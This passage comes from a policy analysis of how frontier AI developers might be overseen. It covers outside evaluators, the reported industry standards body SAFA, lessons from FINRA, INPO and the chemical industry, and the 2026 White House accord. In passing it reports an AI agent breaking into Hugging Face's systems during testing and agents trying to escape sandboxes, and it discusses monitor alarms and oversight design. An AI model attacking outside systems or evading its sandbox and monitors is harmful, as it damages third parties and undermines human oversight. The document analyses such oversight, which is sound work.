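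METR starts out closer to the AI companies than most bank examiners are to banks. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. That may be right as a matter of formal independence, but METR's published work is some evidence against outright capture. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A subtler danger is that an evaluator who fears losing access will soften its wording or postpone the hardest question, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

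Banking has partial remedies. American law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can work for a bank they examined, and regulators rotate the examiners in charge. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Rotation is harder in AI, because few people can do the job and a newcomer needs months to understand a company's systems. Two evaluators from different organizations, each free to publish a disagreement, might work better for now.

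### Secrets, security, staffing and money

Companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having company employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Observers would protect secrets but make interviews less frank. Restricting evaluators to one laboratory at a time is better, and Anthropic has a version of this rule, under which METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site, or letting an AI system summarize it. Given how the AI analysis went in the Hugging Face investigation, a person who had seen the original would need to check the summaries.

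The weights of an unreleased model are worth far more to a thief than most documents. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can lower the risk of theft by working only on the developer's premises and hardware, as METR does at Anthropic, so that no copy of the weights leaves the building. But the developer could then see what the evaluators look at and prepare for their questions.

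Auditors are scarce because few people understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has left out, and most of them work for the companies. Money alone won't solve this. If nine developers each took a team of six, the 54 auditors would cost $27 million a year at an assumed $500,000 each, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting them subcontract and form consortia, so that a firm with expertise in security could join one that knows how to test models. Until there are more auditors, an agreement could assign the few available to the largest training runs and accept lighter checks elsewhere.

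Payment by the audited company is the oldest problem of the four. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Other evaluators have closer ties to AI developers. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together, so Faculty will be testing the models of its parent's business partner. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI has also paid outside assessors in cash or subsidized computing,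 and says payment never depends on the result.

An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still worry about losing next year's contract. If it earns equal fees from five developers, one harsh report puts a fifth of its income at risk. Donations avoid this problem, but they may not be enough to cover every frontier developer for years, and donors have their own views on AI. A common fund would be more reliable. Each developer could pay in proportion to its computing power, and a body that no single developer controls could choose the auditor and set the fee. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already works roughly this way, since bank fees pay for its examiners and banks don't choose their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far chosen all their evaluators themselves.

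## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a shared body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would decide who is qualified to audit frontier developers. Such a body could do this even if each developer still hired its own auditor.

### From an essay to a reported plan

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

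The tests would cover cyberattack, biological threats and attempts by a model to get around its guardrails, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The body would update the tests every quarter. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less capable models from startups or universities. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year.

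The proposal won unusually broad support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the proposal's backers. Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

The White House was considering something similar. Bloomberg reported on July 17, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the US Securities and Exchange Commission. White House staff drafted an executive order, but it was delayed, possibly for two reasons. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards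 Authority for Frontier AI*, says the order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

The White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before it would get involved. If that consensus has to include Meta, Zuckerberg can block a public body by continuing to object.

The companies had begun talks before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI then confirmed the talks on the record. The name, functions and candidates come from a later report by The Information, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Many outlets repeated that report without independently confirming it.

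| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 14 | Hassabis proposes a standards body | His own essay |
| July 17 | The White House is reviewing a plan for a public-private body | Unnamed sources |
| September 13 | The three companies are holding private talks | Unnamed sources |
| September 15 | OpenAI is working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement |
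| September 24 | The body has a tentative name, a list of functions and possible leaders | Unnamed sources |

By early December, none of the three companies had announced a launch, a charter or an appointment.

### Four jobs for the new body

SAFA would support outside organizations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

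SAFA would need standard terms of access for testing. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Standard terms could specify which version of a model the testers get, how much computing they can use and what they may publish. They would also have to cover what happens if the developer keeps training the model during the review, since the testers might otherwise approve a version the developer never releases.

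A 30-day review may also come too late. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks, and began releasing it 27 days later, on September 3. To finish by then, a 30-day review would have had to start before OpenAI reached that conclusion. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, so a review before release would not have prevented it.

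Rules for reporting incidents have to define an incident. An agent that breaks into another company's systems clearly counts, but one that tries to leave its sandbox and fails might not. If a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a week and its monitors raise an alarm on one in 100,000, its staff have 100 alarms a week to review. SAFA could require developers to report within three days whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission, and to submit a monthly count of failed attempts. The rules could also cover safety pauses, since OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after it happened.

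SAFA could easily turn some pledges into requirements. Google promised to publish safety reports but did not say when, which led to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. SAFA could require a report on the day of release. It could also list the records and staff that an embedded evaluator must be able to reach, because OpenAI and Anthropic have interpreted "employee-like" access very differently. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks would be much harder to turn into a requirement. Each company now sets its own threshold, and SAFA's members would have to agree on a single one and a test for it.

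To accredit auditors, SAFA would need to test whether they can do the work. It could give applicants a set of models and company records with ten planted faults, and require them to find at least eight. An auditor with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass 93% of the time, while one with a 60% chance would pass 17% of the time.

Accreditation would also give the companies that fund SAFA indirect control over who may audit them. An auditor that lost its accreditation after a harsh report could lose all its clients, so SAFA would need to publish its criteria and let auditors appeal to people outside the industry. SAFA will probably set its criteria too late for the first appointments. All three companies signed the White House accord, whose signers agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA.

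### Testing, membership and the power to pause

Members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, without giving a reason.

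SAFA could hire faster than a government agency, but it would struggle to do some tests alone, because the people best able to judge whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon work with classified information. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on such tests, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. One sensible division would be for CAISI and the laboratories to run the classified tests and for SAFA to test for loss of control. Either side could test hacking ability, so they would need to share results.

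Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. They want these levels in place from the start because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits. They also warn against certifying a single version of a model, since developers keep changing their models. They would instead certify a developer's processes and monitoring.

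It is also unclear which developers would have to join. 李 reports that the working group doesn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The standards could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA would set. Suppose the standards covered every model within 5% of the best score on a common test. If the best score were 80, a model that scored 75 would be exempt, although it might be nearly as dangerous as the top model.

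A company above the threshold might still refuse to take part. Under the mandatory version of Hassabis's plan, it would lose access to the American market if it refused. According to ITPro, this is the only reason he gives for foreign developers to submit their models. Without government backing, SAFA couldn't offer them this incentive.

Hassabis said his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggests that a common body could set checkpoints that developers would have to meet as their models become more powerful. The September accounts of SAFA list neither power among its functions, and Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined.

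In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi reports Nate Soares of MIRI's complaint that Hassabis would set up a body to find out whether models are dangerous without a plan for what to do if they are. The complaint is only partly fair to Hassabis, whose mandatory tests would at least keep a failed model off the American market. It applies more clearly to SAFA, which could order a pause only if its members gave it that power by contract. They might agree to stop training within a day of a confirmed failure, and to lose a large deposit if they didn't. Expulsion would be a weak penalty unless customers or insurers refused to deal with companies outside SAFA.

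### The body the companies already have

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices, supports research and runs its members' information-sharing agreement. It does not decide whether a member's model is safe enough.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported | Hassabis's proposal |
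|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | None | None at first | Federal |
| Testing of models | Guidance for developers | Support for outside testers, and possibly its own tests | Its own tests, with federal agencies |
| Companies covered | Members | Undecided | Every developer of a frontier model |
| Accreditation of auditors | No | Yes | Not a stated function |
| A failed test | No procedure | Undecided | Eventually no release in the United States |

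According to 李, a participant in the forum's work doubts that another organization would solve the problem, and thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new body. The forum's record partly supports this view, because its members have not made public the details of the incidents they share with each other. SAFA's accreditation of auditors would be a real addition, but its other functions could easily turn into more guidance that members are free to ignore, unless SAFA can publish a finding that one of its funders dislikes.

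### Who would run it

For chief executive, the working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. The possible scientific advisers the group has discussed include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

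All these names come from unnamed sources, and accounts differ on how far the search has gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while Asianet Newsable reports only that the group considered them. 李 writes that the group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Asianet Newsable also reports that some of the companies' representatives still hope for a federal role, which would be a reason to choose people with ties to both parties.

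Most of the staff would need more technical skills. People who test a model's hacking ability must know how to break into networks themselves. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test was badly designed. Biological tests require scientists who can recognize a dangerous procedure. An auditor who verifies a pause should ideally have run large training jobs. Nguyen and colleagues consider the scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way.

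SAFA would also need an excellent security team. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

According to The Straits Times, Hassabis argued that SAFA would need substantial funding to attract top technical talent and pay for large-scale testing. A private body can avoid government pay scales, but it would still have to compete with the shares that developers give their staff. For example, if an engineer earns $400,000 in salary and $800,000 in shares each year at a frontier developer, and SAFA offers $500,000 a year, the engineer would earn $2.1 million less over three years at SAFA. Matching the developer's offer for 100 such engineers would raise SAFA's annual pay bill from $50 million to $120 million, or $40 million from each of the three founders.

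The founders could afford that. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the body could recruit more cheaply by paying for students' training in return for work afterwards. American intelligence agencies use similar programs to deal with the same pay gap. Such a program would help in a few years, but it wouldn't provide staff in time for an opening in early 2027.

### Conflicts of interest and the budget

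Recruits from OpenAI or Anthropic may own valuable shares in those companies. If a tester holds $5 million in a developer's shares and a failed test would cut the share price by 10%, failing the model would cost the tester $500,000, a full year's pay in the example above. SAFA could require recruits to sell such shares before they start. If they can't sell yet, it could bar them from testing that company's models.

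The two possible scientific advisers have conflicts of a different kind. If Barnes helped write the qualifications for auditors, she would be writing rules for METR, which already evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano would advise SAFA on how to divide its work with CAISI, which he also advises. He also sits on the board of the foundation that controls one of SAFA's founders. The two have close professional ties, since METR began as a project of a research center that Christiano founded. SAFA could keep each of them out of decisions that affect their other organizations, but some of those are decisions where their expertise would be most useful.

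Excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would be worse, because it would rule out many of the people who understand how developers train frontier models. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Rules for people leaving SAFA matter just as much. A tester who expects to join Google has a reason to judge its models leniently. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules that make evaluation "a profession rather than a waystation to frontier company employment". SAFA could take testers off a company's models as soon as they discuss a job there, then make them wait a year before starting it, probably with pay. If 15 of the 100 specialists left each year, each on a salary of $500,000, the waiting periods would cost $7.5 million a year. Companies could also lend engineers to SAFA to build testing tools,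 as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but those engineers shouldn't evaluate models from their employer or its rivals.

Whoever controls SAFA's budget could undo all these rules. With three equal contributors, one company's departure would remove a third of SAFA's income. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit money and model access together for several years, so that neither can be quietly withdrawn. If each founder promised $40 million a year for five years and had to pay the remainder on leaving early, a company that left after two years would owe $120 million. That would protect the staff's salaries, but it is probably too little to keep a company from leaving to avoid a long pause.

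If the founders voted on the budget each year, they could cut it to punish a harsh finding. A fixed formula for contributions would prevent this, as would a board with more independent members than company representatives. Nguyen and colleagues warn that independent members can also develop conflicts of interest over time. They would therefore spend industry money on shared testing tools and none of it on writing the standards. Separate institutions would do the evaluations.

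SAFA would depart from this design if its founders paid for the standards as well as the tools. Government funding could also create a conflict of interest. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus points out that the US government was considering taking a stake in AI companies, which would give it a financial interest in the models it oversees.

### Objections from outside the group

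Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reports that Meta wants each company to be responsible for its own products, without a public or private body governing them all. Huang, Nvidia's CEO, calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and worries that regulation could slow innovation. Nvidia sells chips to companies racing to build AI, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

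Their argument works well for faults that mainly hurt a company's own customers, who can go elsewhere, but badly for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, whose victim had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test. Meta's engineers also can't fix a fault in a rival's model. Meta and Nvidia have since agreed to hire external auditors under the White House accord, so they seem to object less to outside checks than to a common body with authority over them.

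Cohere, a Canadian developer, objects to who would make the rules. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, although he agrees that AI needs guardrails. BetaKit reports that Cohere signed the Paris Declaration and so agreed to permit some independent testing.

Hassabis's proposal partly answers Gomez by exempting models below the frontier and giving the open-source community seats on the board. But no account of SAFA mentions such seats, and developers who join later would have to accept standards the founders had already written. SAFA could reduce this problem by publishing its drafts and giving a vote to any developer likely to reach the threshold within a year.

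Developers of open models also have reason to worry that a test of safeguards would favor closed models, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Supporters of testing can reply that checks before release matter more for open models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. SAFA could test what an open model can do with its safeguards removed. A model without dangerous abilities would then pass, whether or not its developer published the weights.

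Other critics think industry-run oversight is too weak. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear plan for making them mandatory and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The Hassabis proposal includes a move to mandatory rules but sets no date for it, and the three companies can't make the rules mandatory without a government.

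The lack of a government partner matters most for Chinese developers. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis's mandatory tests would have given Moonshot a reason to cooperate if it wanted American customers. ITPro reports that China has called for a global AI organization open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. Its developers are therefore unlikely to submit their models to a body run by three American companies.

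## Industry-run oversight in finance and nuclear power

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are modeling their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA can put a member out of business, a power that three companies can't simply give to a body of their own. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has much weaker formal powers, but American utilities have mostly done what it asks for more than forty years. The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with even weaker powers, and participating companies cut their pollution more slowly than other companies did.

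### Why brokers can't walk away from FINRA

With few exceptions, federal law requires a brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The law firm WSHB says expulsion effectively excludes a firm from the securities industry. A firm that resigned to escape a fine would also have to give up its business.

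FINRA conducted 970 examinations scheduled by risk in 2025. At that rate, an average firm would have one about every three years. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific causes, such as complaints. Its Rule 8210 lets investigators demand documents and testimony from members and their employees, and FINRA can bar people who refuse. By contrast, the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic have only the access each company agreed to.

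These powers cover only the brokerage business. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, over which FINRA said it had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business and also missed the fraud. An AI oversight body that could examine only released models could similarly miss problems with models used internally.

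The annual report and FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) give these figures:

| | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Staff, end of 2025 | About 3,700, down from 4,200 a year earlier |
| Operating expenses, 2026 budget | $1,224 million |
| Operating revenues, 2026 budget | $1,623 million |
| Fines, 2025 | $77.6 million |
| Restitution to customers, 2025 | $17.1 million |
| Firms, 2025 | 1 expelled, 4 suspended |
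| People, 2025 | 187 barred, 235 suspended |

The fines come to about $24,000 per member, a minor expense for a large brokerage. Barring someone from the industry is much harsher because it ends their career there. The proposals for AI mostly penalize companies, and shareholders pay those penalties. A manager who could be barred from working at any frontier developer would have a personal reason not to hide a failed test.

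Members pay most of FINRA's income through fees that depend on their revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. FINRA has to file any fee change with the SEC, so a few dissatisfied members can't cut its budget. It also leaves fines out of its operating budget and doesn't consider them when it sets staff pay, so it doesn't need fines to cover its costs and its investigators don't earn more by imposing large ones.

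The SEC approves nearly all of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can review its penalties. FINRA moved to expel Alpine Securities in a fast-track proceeding for violating an order to stop breaking FINRA's rules. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the expulsion would take effect immediately, before any review by the SEC. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review had passed, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The court thought Alpine would probably win under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to a private body without an agency in charge.

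If Congress made membership of an AI body compulsory, an agency would probably need the power to overrule that body. A developer facing expulsion might be able to keep training models while the agency considered its appeal. A few months could matter in a race between developers, so the law would have to provide for a temporary halt to training during the review.

### The fight over FINRA's board

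FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* sets the board at 16 to 25 governors and requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 10 seats for the industry, one for the chief executive and 11 to 14 for the public. Seven of the industry seats are reserved for firms of particular sizes, including three for small firms, so the largest brokers can't hold all 10.

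The public majority goes back to a scandal over how dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers almost never quoted prices for many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and was responsible for policing the dealers. In 1996, the SEC found that the organization had not enforced its rules adequately and that the dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC's order required independent public representation.

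FINRA asked the SEC on November 2, 2026, to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. In support, FINRA says that its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff now decide enforcement cases, and that the board would benefit from more industry expertise. The sale addresses the specific conflict of 1996 well, but brokers still have an interest in lenient rules. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors, warns that an industry's self-regulator may behave like a cartel, and that public governors are a safeguard only if they are independent enough.

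Members have also put pressure on FINRA's enforcement. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. The drop could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is policing them less. In June 2026, two outside experts gave FINRA 24 recommendations that would address many of the firms' complaints, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. For example, investigators would consult a firm before demanding its documents. That could prevent wasteful requests, but it would also give a dishonest firm a warning.

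Some members of Congress want to move FINRA's powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that a bill to do so has made little progress, and that hundreds of employees left the SEC last year. The government would also have to replace the industry fees that now pay for inspections.

FINRA and the exchanges jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades across American stock and options markets. On November 20, the SEC proposed to control it directly after concluding that dividing its governance among 29 owners had made it difficult to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. AI developers that pooled their computing records to verify a pause would need a single operator for the same reason.

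### How INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

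The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, but it turned much of the public against nuclear power. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that utilities learned from it that the worst plant in the country could ruin all of them. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to care how other utilities trained their operators.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview them and read their records. The engineers on loan know what a well-run control room looks like, and they take useful ideas back to their own utilities. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

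INPO doesn't publish its plant ratings. Rees describes INPO's president presenting them at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, naming each plant. A chief executive whose plant is badly run has to sit among peers whose businesses it endangers. Rees thinks this embarrassment gave INPO much of its influence.

The utilities' mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every utility may have to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns.

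INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can. Rees calls the NRC the "gorilla in the closet", and his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. The case is evidence that INPO's criticism could change a company's leadership, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

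Confidential ratings make it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes to inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but they also prevent the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. INPO's oversight also tempted the NRC to do less itself. In 1982, Congress told the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training plant workers, and the agency chose to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programs. A court ruled in 1990 that the NRC had to issue binding requirements.

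### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the 2000s, the typical number was zero. The average plant produced 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. A plant whose equipment rarely fails tends to be both productive and safe, though output isn't itself a measure of safety.

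Researchers can't easily tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Over the same years, the NRC issued many new requirements and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Operators also gained experience, and some of the weakest plants closed. In a 2012 study, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked the later deregulation and consolidation of the industry to a roughly 10% rise in plants' operating performance.

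Rees relied mainly on interviews and documents, which are good evidence of how INPO influenced executives but can't show how many accidents it prevented. Both INPO and the NRC missed damage that had been growing for years at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

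### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared stricter laws and a loss of public trust. In 1988, their trade association began requiring members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and transport. For more than a decade, the association didn't require outside audits of whether members followed the codes, and it had no real penalty for members that broke them.

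Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic releases that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by the toxicity of the chemicals, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could join for the reputation and leave the costly work to others.

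Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and estimated that taking part in the program raised a plant's pollution by about 16%. But in another study the same year, they found that the program greatly reduced accidents. This difference fits Rees's argument, since an explosion at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation, while slightly higher emissions rarely make the news. AI developers that police themselves might likewise prevent their agents from attacking other companies but neglect risks that outsiders can't see, such as poor monitoring of internal use.

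The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, so these results are evidence about a program without checks, not about Responsible Care today.

### What carries over to AI

| | Brokers (FINRA) | Nuclear utilities (INPO) | Chemical companies (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | Frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others from one firm's accident | Usually limited | Severe | Severe after a disaster | Limited so far |
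| Number of firms | About 3,200 | Several dozen at first | More than 100 | About a dozen |
| Shared measures of safety | Detailed rules | Yes | Toxic releases, but no common targets | No |
| Regulator behind the body | SEC | NRC | None with a role in the program | None |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Little at first | Strong | Strong |

Frontier developers have less reason than nuclear utilities to fear a rival's accident. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn people against all of them, but a business that lost confidence in OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could move its work to Anthropic or Google. A moderate accident at one developer may therefore help the others. A disaster that turned the public against all advanced AI would hurt every developer, but an agreement reached only after such a disaster would come too late to prevent it.

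Developers could create a shared interest in preventing accidents by copying the nuclear industry's pooled liability. Suppose five developers each owe $2 billion if any of them causes a major accident, and each has a 2% chance of causing one in a given year. Each developer would pay an average of about $160 million a year for its four rivals' accidents. Inspections that halved the risk would therefore be worth up to $80 million a year to each developer, not counting the benefit to the public. The members would still have to agree on what counts as a major accident.

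Peer pressure should be easier among frontier developers because there are so few of them that their chief executives could hear one another's ratings in one meeting. But FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 members and lose little in fees, whereas an AI body that expelled a founding member would lose much of its budget and any leverage over one of the leading developers.

An AI oversight body with few members would also have few engineers to borrow for inspections. In the 1980s, an engineer from Arizona could inspect a nuclear plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help their own utility win customers, because most utilities had a local monopoly. An engineer qualified to inspect OpenAI would usually come from a direct rival. Engineers from rival companies could still inspect how a developer guards its model weights or responds to alarms, while evaluators who don't work for any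 developer examine its training methods.

Competition doesn't rule out self-regulation. INPO continued after many nuclear plants began selling power in competitive markets in the late 1990s, although those plants gain little by hiding their methods from one another. Brokers compete fiercely, but the law requires them to belong to FINRA whether or not they trust each other. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, even though oil companies guard their technology. The commission wanted this body kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but the industry set up its safety center inside the institute.

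Agreed measures of safety may take longer to develop in AI than in nuclear power. An automatic reactor shutdown is easy to count and costs the utility money, so a plant with fewer of them is usually both safer and more profitable. In AI, better safety often costs more, as OpenAI's new monitoring does. Counting incidents also penalizes honest developers, since a company with poor monitors will record fewer escapes by its agents. Inspectors could avoid this by watching people work, as INPO's teams do. For example, they could set off a false alarm without warning and time how long the developer takes to halt the model. OpenAI already has a 30-minute rule for alarms that inspectors could test.

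No American agency licenses the training of frontier models, so none could order a developer to stop training the way the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic is evidence that the government can intervene quickly. An agency with the power to stop training could act on an industry body's findings, for example after two bad ratings in a row. There is also a risk that officials will treat the body as a reason to put off legislation, much as the NRC relied on INPO's training program instead of writing its own rules.

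FINRA's predecessor and INPO both began work after Congress had created the government agencies that backed them. The AI companies plan to start their oversight body first and hope that the government joins later. Until it does, a developer that ignores a bad rating would mainly risk embarrassment.

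## The White House Accord of September 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no government partner yet for their standards body, but they and three other companies signed a safety pledge with President Donald Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The signatories include all five of the main American frontier developers, whereas Google and Meta did not join the Paris Declaration six weeks later.

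Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Business Standard. Unlike a constitution, which courts enforce, the accord has no enforcer, so the comparison is poor. In June, Trump had ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. That scheme is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Four layers and a promise to meet

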